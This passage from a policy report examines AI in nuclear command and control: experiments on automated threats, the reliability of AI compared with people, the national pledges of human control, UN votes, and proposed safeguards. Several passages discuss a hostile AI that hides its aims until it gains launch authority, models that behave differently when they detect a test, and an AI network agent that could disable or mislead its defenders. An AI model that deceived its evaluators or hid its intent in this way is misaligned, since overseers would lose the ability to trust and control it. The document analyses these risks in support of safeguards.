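| Public, 2024 | Similar results | Nuclear use again seemed more likely, but the difference in willingness to defy Putin was not statistically significant |
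| MPs, 2024 | Estimated chance of nuclear use rose from 34% to about 39% | Estimated chance was almost the same, but support for defying Putin was 9 points lower |

The MPs were more willing to back down from an automated threat even though they did not think it much more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer as they can with a person. The MPs might also have had a better excuse to offer voters for backing down, because the machine was unprecedented.

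The experiments are good evidence that automation could make a threat more effective, but the effect was modest and inconsistent. The participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, including that the automatic system was switched on. This would be very hard to establish in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that a state would not want to reveal its source code, and that it could bluff to get the benefit without the risk. Orlando doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance with a ban, and thinks that attackers who suspected automatic retaliation would be more cautious. But if suspicion is enough to deter an attack, a state has less reason to build the system.

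A real machine could also start a war after its threat had succeeded. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance each day of mistaking ordinary activity for the forbidden attack. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of an accidental launch would be about 3%, even if the opponent gave in on the first day. The launcher in the experiment would be especially prone to such mistakes because it reacted to conventional missiles and aircraft, which are common near a war. The public in the 2023 experiment rated an accidental launch 13 points more likely with automation, but the MPs' ratings showed no significant difference.

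Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automating nuclear weapons. They want states to protect their ability to retaliate, so that those states have less reason to build an automated system and are harder to coerce with one.

### Would a better-than-human AI be safer?

Human leaders panic, misjudge their opponents and sometimes act irrationally. Even experts can choose badly when they aren't in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, played by groups that included military officers and government officials. In one scenario, 11–21% of the groups that could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network launched a nuclear attack. If an AI made fewer mistakes than people, refusing to use it might lead to more deaths.

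Suppose that a president would launch by mistake in one of every 1,000 serious false alarms, and that an AI did so in only one of every 10,000 tests. By that measure, the AI is ten times safer. But suppose there is a 2% chance that the tests missed a flaw that would make the AI launch by mistake half the time in some unfamiliar kind of crisis. In such a crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 1%, ten times the president's. To prefer the AI in that crisis, a government would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the AI had no such flaw.

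A president can have hidden flaws too, and a fair comparison would have to include the chance of a breakdown or a delusion in the president's figure. But colleagues might recognise these from experience, whereas an AI that worked perfectly on familiar problems might give no sign before it failed on a new one.

Replacing many people with copies of one AI would also make errors more likely to coincide. Suppose three officers must all approve a launch, and each would wrongly approve it 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. Three identical copies of an AI with the same error rate and the same information could all be wrong 10% of the time. Each copy would have to be much more reliable than an officer for the group to be as safe. The real gap would be smaller, because officers have similar training and hear the same alarm, so their errors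 aren't fully independent.

Using copies of one AI has an advantage where any one decision-maker could start a war alone. If nine leaders each had an independent 1% chance of launching by mistake, the chance that at least one did so would be about 8.6%. If all nine states used the same AI, with a 1% chance of a flaw that affected every copy, the chance of any mistaken launch would be only 1%, but all nine states might then launch together. Rival states are also unlikely to trust the same AI with their weapons, so the more realistic danger is that one state uses copies of a single system for warning, advice and approval.

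The comparison changes again if the AI might be hostile. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system is unreliable, in which case it fails 10% of its tests. If it passes 50 independent tests, the chance that it is unreliable falls to about 0.005%. If there is instead a 1% chance that the system is hostile and behaves perfectly until it gets launch authority, that chance is still about 1% after 50 successful tests. A good record can rule out many kinds of error, but it is almost no evidence against hostility that the system hides until it has launch authority. The same is true of a person who hides hostile intent, but a hostile president would still need crews to carry out the order.

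A better-than-human AI might be more useful as a veto on launches. If a launch required the approval of both the president and an AI, and the AI blocked half of the president's mistaken orders, there would be half as many mistaken launches. A flawed or hostile AI could not then start a war by itself. But it could block retaliation against a real attack, and an enemy that learned how to trigger a refusal could stop the state from using its weapons. Governments that want their weapons to work whenever the president gives the order would probably reject this too.

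### Which ban do the arguments support?

| Argument | No AI in launch authority | No AI in advice or targeting either | No AI anywhere in NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are irreversible | Strong support if the system can fire on a warning | Some support if advice hurries the decision | Little support |
| Nobody can test it on a real war | Strong support | Strong for judging an enemy's intentions, weaker for routine planning | Little support where real data exist |
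| People may refuse | Moderate support | Some support if advice makes refusal less likely | Little support |
| A person must be responsible | Strong support | Some support if leaders can't question the advice | Little support |
| Nobody can check its motives | Strong support for advanced AI, none for fixed rules | Strong support for advanced AI | Some support for advanced agents that control networks |

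All five arguments support denying AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but there is disagreement about how far the ban should extend. Shanahan wants people to control both authorising and carrying out a launch. In the ChinaTalk interview, Chris McGuire said that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that "all bets are off" once the weapons start flying, and that AI might make some later decisions about their use. Pranay Vaddi imagined a president approving one overall plan, after which autonomous weapons would find and attack their targets without further approval.

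The case for relaxing the ban after the first strike is weak. A war that has killed 100,000 people can still go on to kill 100 million, so later launches need at least as much care as the first. The fighting might also damage sensors and communications, which would make an AI system less reliable just as it gained more authority. McGuire himself would rule out fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems for the foreseeable future, and thinks the value of a clear rule could outweigh the small military advantage.

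A ban on AI advice is harder to judge. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing systems could amplify leaders' mental blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. A Nuclear Threat Initiative study that drew on interviews with 32 experts (NTI, 2025) raised the concern that human control may be necessary but not sufficient if AI makes the information behind a decision unreliable. But human advisers have blind spots too, and banning software would not make a crisis simpler. RUSI expects AI to help people think about escalation and bargaining under uncertainty. That benefit is most plausible in peacetime, when people have time to question the results.

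A partial ban on advice would fit the arguments better. It would stop AI from telling a president during an alarm that an enemy intends to attack or which response to choose, but planners could still use it for exercises and to find errors in their plans. In targeting, the greatest concern is a system that identifies enemy missiles to destroy in a pre-emptive strike, because a wrong prediction could start a nuclear war even if a person approved every attack.

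The widest ban has the least support. It would exclude both software that checks sensors for faults and the semi-automated warning systems that Agahi says are already in use. Lin (2025) accepts that fears about escalation and accidents are well founded, but thinks they are only a small part of what analysts should discuss about AI and nuclear weapons. Cyber defence is the hardest case. If attackers use AI to search for flaws in a command network, defenders without it may find those flaws too late. But an AI agent with enough access to repair the network might also be able to disable or mislead it, so the argument about motives still applies. Defenders could reduce that danger by having the AI search a separate copy of the network and letting people decide which repairs to install.

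## What have governments promised, and what would make human control real?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. These promises come close to the narrowest ban, which would deny AI only the authority to launch. But they differ in what people must control, none is a treaty, and the states have not agreed on any way to check each other's compliance.

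### The wording of the promises

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of official statements, includes none from Israel or North Korea. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about them would confirm that it does. North Korea provides for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command system, but has not said whether a person would have to order it.

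| State | Wording | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States (May 2026) | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information, decision and execution |
| France and the United Kingdom (August 2022, with the United States) | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Information, decision and execution |
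| China (November 2024, with the United States) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| India (October 2026) | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | The decision |
| Pakistan | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| Russia (2026) | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

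Some of these states have used different wording elsewhere. Pakistan endorsed the broader French and British wording at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, but did not say which ones are relevant. India's wording comes from a UN speech reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In February, India's foreign secretary had promised human control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which could also include decisions about targets or alert levels.

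The differences matter most when AI supplies the information for a decision. Suppose software interprets satellite data as a missile attack and drafts three possible responses. The president chooses one, and officers carry it out. This would satisfy Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, because a person decided to use the weapons. It might break the US promise of May 2026, which also requires a human in the loop for informing the president.

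Nobody has defined what it means to keep a human "in the loop" when software summarises intelligence. The Pentagon's 2012 definition requires a person to select and authorise specific targets, which makes sense for firing a weapon but not for summarising intelligence. If an officer read the software's conclusion and passed it on, the government could claim that a human was in the loop, even if the officer had no way to check the conclusion.

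The US wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's version leaves out those words and adds "in all cases". The new wording could require a person at every step of the process, or only somewhere in every launch decision. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the old version, and the administration probably intended it that way.

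A dead-hand system like the Soviet Perimeter is a harder case. If a leader switched one on during a crisis and it later launched missiles by itself, the government could argue that a person had decided in advance to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese, Indian and Russian wording doesn't clearly rule out such a launch. The American, French and British wording is clearer because it also requires human involvement in executing the decision.

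US law covers less than the administration's promise. In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the rule that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This covers the execution of the decision but not the information the president relies on. If a president followed false AI advice and an officer then turned a key, the requirement would still be met. The section is also a statement of policy, and Congress used the word "should".

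Russia objects to much of the vocabulary other states use. In comments to the UN in December 2024, it called human control of AI weapons an important constraint and accepted that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them. The objection is reasonable, as the confusion over "in the loop" shows. But "a decisive role" is no clearer, and a government that wanted precise obligations could propose its own definitions.

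### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) is the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demands human control and oversight of the whole command system, not only of the decision to launch. It also urges the nuclear states to publish policies confirming that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons, and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies.

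On 1 December 2025, 118 states voted for the resolution, nine voted against it and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarised most of their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover risks outside command systems and to recognise that states differ in how they manage these systems and how much they disclose.

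France and the United Kingdom opposed a resolution that quotes their promise with approval. Their stated objection fits the text, since the only benefits of AI it mentions are for nuclear disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons. They may also have worried that the resolution demands "control and oversight" of an entire system without defining either term. A critic could use that demand against automated sensors that have been in service for decades.

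On the same day, 167 states in the Assembly voted for a broader resolution on military AI, which arranged further talks. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but now warned of a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It then stayed away from the talks in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026). France, the United Kingdom and China did not oppose the broader resolution, so they seem to object specifically to outside scrutiny of nuclear command.

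Resolution 80/23 isn't legally binding. RSIS values it mainly because it keeps the subject on the UN's agenda, while the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes it as limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. India gave its October speech in the disarmament committee's debate on nuclear weapons, before the committee voted, so the speech doesn't show whether the Assembly has adopted a successor resolution.

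### Treaties and summits

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended in May without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Kimball reports that these five removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations or even hold urgent discussions. The US and Russian promises in the table come from national reports that the two governments submitted for this conference. But the five have not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice.

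In October the UN's disarmament committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution that mentioned the conference's failure and called on the nuclear-weapon states to fully meet their obligations. According to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), 150 countries supported it, Russia and China voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

Countries that reject nuclear weapons have gone further. On 4 December 2026 the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that the members warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command and communications. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

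The members have no nuclear weapons themselves, so they can only try to influence the states that do. Melissa Parke, who heads a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, thinks the conference influenced them. But her examples were a British inquiry into the treatment of veterans of nuclear tests and a French law on compensation for test victims. Those steps are far easier for a government than changing its nuclear command system. The same declaration also rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to sign a text on AI that includes that phrase.

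Talks on autonomous weapons have also failed to produce binding rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts the talks, has 128 members and makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Before a meeting in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. The members instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes this outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia, and notes that the deal leaves open whether any future rules would be binding.

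An agreement on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't cover nuclear launch decisions. It could still reduce the nuclear danger if it restricted drones that hunt for missile launchers without a person choosing each target.

Voluntary agreements have become weaker on human control over nuclear decisions. The United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and its first draft included such control. Kimball notes that the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A separate series of summits, REAIM, produced the 2024 text that Pakistan endorsed. That text lacks support from the United States, Russia and China, and it covers so many other subjects that it gives little attention to nuclear command.

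### Separating warning from launch

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will mean little unless states agree on operational safeguards. Kimball first proposes keeping AI software used for early warning physically disconnected from the systems used to authorize a launch. An error or intruder in the warning network then could not directly trigger a launch.

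How much this separation helps depends on how readily the people between the two systems believe a false warning. Suppose, for illustration, that the warning software gives a convincing false warning of an attack once every ten years. If it could launch missiles itself, it would start a war about once a decade. If it can only warn presidents, and they would wrongly launch in one of every 100 such cases, the average wait for a war rises to 1,000 years. But if years of accurate warnings have led presidents to trust the software, and they would launch in one of every five cases, the average wait is only 50 years.

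It could also fail in practice, as it did when a misconfigured router exposed servers in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Engineers would have to look for indirect links too, such as a maintenance computer that connects to both networks or a supplier that updates the software on both.

The measure would add little delay, because a US launch order is only about 150 characters long and people can write and check one quickly. The larger drawback is that a state would need duplicate equipment and would lose some of the benefits of connecting its networks. The Pentagon's plan to integrate nuclear command with its network for conventional war could make the separation harder to maintain. A state that wanted a dead hand would have to reject the measure, because such a system needs a link from sensors to weapons.

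### Keeping AI out of target selection

Kimball would also bar militaries from using AI to select nuclear targets, both in existing war plans and in "adaptive" plans that change during a war. This would prevent an algorithm from adding a target because of a bad prediction, such as mistaking a routine exercise at a missile base for preparations to fire. It would also keep an AI with aims of its own from shaping the options a president sees.

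It is hard to decide where target selection begins. Reports on the Iran war disagreed about whether Claude had suggested targets or only identified points of interest. A nuclear planner could obey the ban while choosing from 50 sites that software had picked out of 10,000. To prevent this, the ban would also have to cover the software that searches the images, and militaries want that software for ordinary intelligence work.

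People would still make mistakes. Outdated information probably contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, and a human planner can rely on an old database as easily as a machine can. A ban on all AI in targeting would also exclude software that warns planners when a building's use has changed. It would be better to let software flag problems with targets but not propose them, because a mistaken proposal could kill people, while a mistaken warning could delay planners.

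This measure would probably reduce military effectiveness the most. Without AI, planners would be slower to find mobile launchers and to revise their plans after an attack. A government that wants to destroy as many enemy missiles as possible would consider this a serious loss. The delay would reassure its opponent, because missiles that are harder to target are less likely to face a surprise attack.

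### Fail-safe reviews and independent testing

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a state's nuclear systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take account of AI. It warns that AI may undermine three assumptions of earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

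Such a review would be especially good at finding hidden connections between systems. Suppose that satellites and radars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a false attack during some period. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong together is one in a million. If a tenth of each system's errors come from an AI component that both use, that chance rises about 100-fold, to 1 in 10,000. Testing each system on its own would not reveal the shared component, because each would still have the same error rate, but reviewers could find it by tracing where the software came from.

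Before the 1979 false alarm, an independent reviewer with enough authority might have persuaded the government to pay for the separate test computer NORAD had asked for. But reviewers can miss problems nobody has imagined, such as the moonrise at Thule, and software can change soon after a review.

In independent testing, people outside the developer and the military command try to make the system fail. They could feed it data from past false alarms, disconnect sensors or insert a fake attack, then count how often it passes on a wrong conclusion. This would catch many ordinary errors and security weaknesses. If officers took part, the tests would also show whether they notice when the software is wrong.

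Testing reveals less about an AI that behaves differently when it knows about the test, as the models in Chupilkin's experiment did. Testers can try to disguise a test, but a very capable model might still recognise it. A more basic limit, according to RSIS, is the lack of data and benchmarks for judging AI in nuclear command.

A successful test also applies only to the version tested. If a supplier updated its model every three months and a full test took two months, the military would spend most of its time using an older version that had passed while a newer one was being tested. It could instead keep the old version for years, but then it would miss some improvements and might miss fixes for newly discovered security flaws.

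The two measures need people who understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations, and such people are hard to find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that the developers of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. The reviewers would also need access to some of the state's most closely guarded secrets, and a spy among them could do great damage. These drawbacks are real but small compared with the cost of the weapons, and a government can accept them without waiting for its rivals.

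### More time to decide

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter a nuclear attack. The first change would give people time to find errors. If a US president could wait hours instead of having to decide in about seven minutes, it would be clear that an alarm was false when no warheads arrived.

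A longer deadline would also make the other safeguards more useful, because people would have time to compare sensor readings and question an AI system's conclusion. It would remove one of the main reasons for using AI, the fear that people are too slow.

Extra time helps much less against errors that develop slowly. A leader who has read misleading summaries for a month may still be wrong after another day of thought. A promise about the sole purpose of nuclear weapons wouldn't slow a decision, but it would rule out nuclear strikes in response to a conventional defeat.

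The risk of waiting to retaliate depends on which weapons a state has. The United States could lose its silo missiles, but its submarines at sea would probably survive. A state with few hidden weapons would risk more. Both would also need leaders and communications that could survive an attack, or there might be nobody able to respond. Supporters of prompt retaliation fear that an enemy might see these weaknesses as a reason to strike first.

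States could build in a physical delay before launch by storing warheads away from missiles, as China, India and Pakistan are thought to do. Since 1998, India has promoted a UN resolution that calls for lowering the alert status of nuclear weapons. The usual objection to separate storage is that in a crisis both sides might rush to put their warheads back on missiles, and the faster one might gain an advantage. This is less of a problem if each side also has weapons that the other cannot find.

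### Reporting and verification

The last of these measures is for nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks. The experts could discuss further limits and might also settle what "human control" means. This builds on the voluntary reporting in resolution 80/23, which lets states withhold information for national security reasons.

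Reports could keep a government from assuming the worst about a rival. If Washington believed that Beijing had automated its retaliation, for example, it might automate its own. Reports would not stop a malfunction or help during a fast-moving crisis, and a state could lie in them. They could also reveal weaknesses to an attacker, but a government could reduce that risk by stating that no AI system can transmit a launch order and keeping secret how its network prevents this.

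The main problem is checking whether any of these promises are true.

| Measure | What a rival might be able to check | What it could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate warning and launch networks | Cables and equipment, if it could visit | A hidden link, or one that engineers add later |
| No AI in target selection | Published rules | Planners who use the software anyway |
| Fail-safe reviews | A published summary | Problems that the government found and ignored |
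| Independent testing | The methods and the testers' qualifications | A different version in actual use |
| More time to decide | Warheads in storage, if it could visit | Secret plans for a quick launch |
| Reporting to experts | Whether reports match budgets, contracts and intelligence | Programmes that the reports leave out |

Older arms control agreements mostly limited objects that the other side could count. Kimball proposes a freeze on strategic launchers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550, and France and the United Kingdom together have about 96. Satellites and other remote intelligence could detect most violations because a missile silo takes a long time to build. Software has no visible size or location, and an engineer can copy or replace it in minutes. A target list also looks the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

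Nuclear command would also be difficult to inspect, because to prove that two networks are separate, a state would have to show a rival how both work, and the rival could use this knowledge to attack them. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, allowed inspections of missiles and bombers but not of command networks. It expired in early 2026, so even those inspections would now require a new agreement.

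But not all of these measures need verification. A state that separates its networks, reviews them and tests its software reduces its own risk of an accidental launch, even if its rival does nothing. The rival benefits too, since it would be the likely victim of that launch. Verification matters more for the limits on targeting and prompt retaliation, because a government may believe it would lose a military advantage if it complied and its rival cheated. Governments could therefore adopt the other measures now and negotiate over those limits.

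### Limits set by AI companies

Private companies make much of the most capable AI and can refuse to supply it for particular purposes, which could prevent uses that no law forbids. For example, a company could sell a model for analysing intelligence on the condition that nobody uses it to choose nuclear targets.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though not about nuclear weapons, shows how a government may respond when a company tries to limit military use of its AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security.

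Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

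The government's argument would be stronger for nuclear command than for most other uses. The weapons have to work whenever the president gives a valid order, and a supplier that could switch off or alter part of the system might prevent that, whether on purpose, by mistake or because someone had hacked the supplier. But this is also a reason not to make nuclear command depend on a commercial model. If the military took full control of a copy of the model, the company could no longer disable that copy, but it also couldn't see whether the military was respecting the company's limits.

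A company's refusal is also easy to get around. A government can turn to a competitor, develop its own model or use one that anyone can download. A supplier may also have little control during a war. In the Iran war, the military kept using Claude in its targeting system during the dispute. Rival states can't rely on a company's limits either, because they can't see the contracts and the company can change its policy. Kimball thinks AI company leaders have a moral responsibility to help but "cannot be counted on", and wants legislation and international agreements instead.
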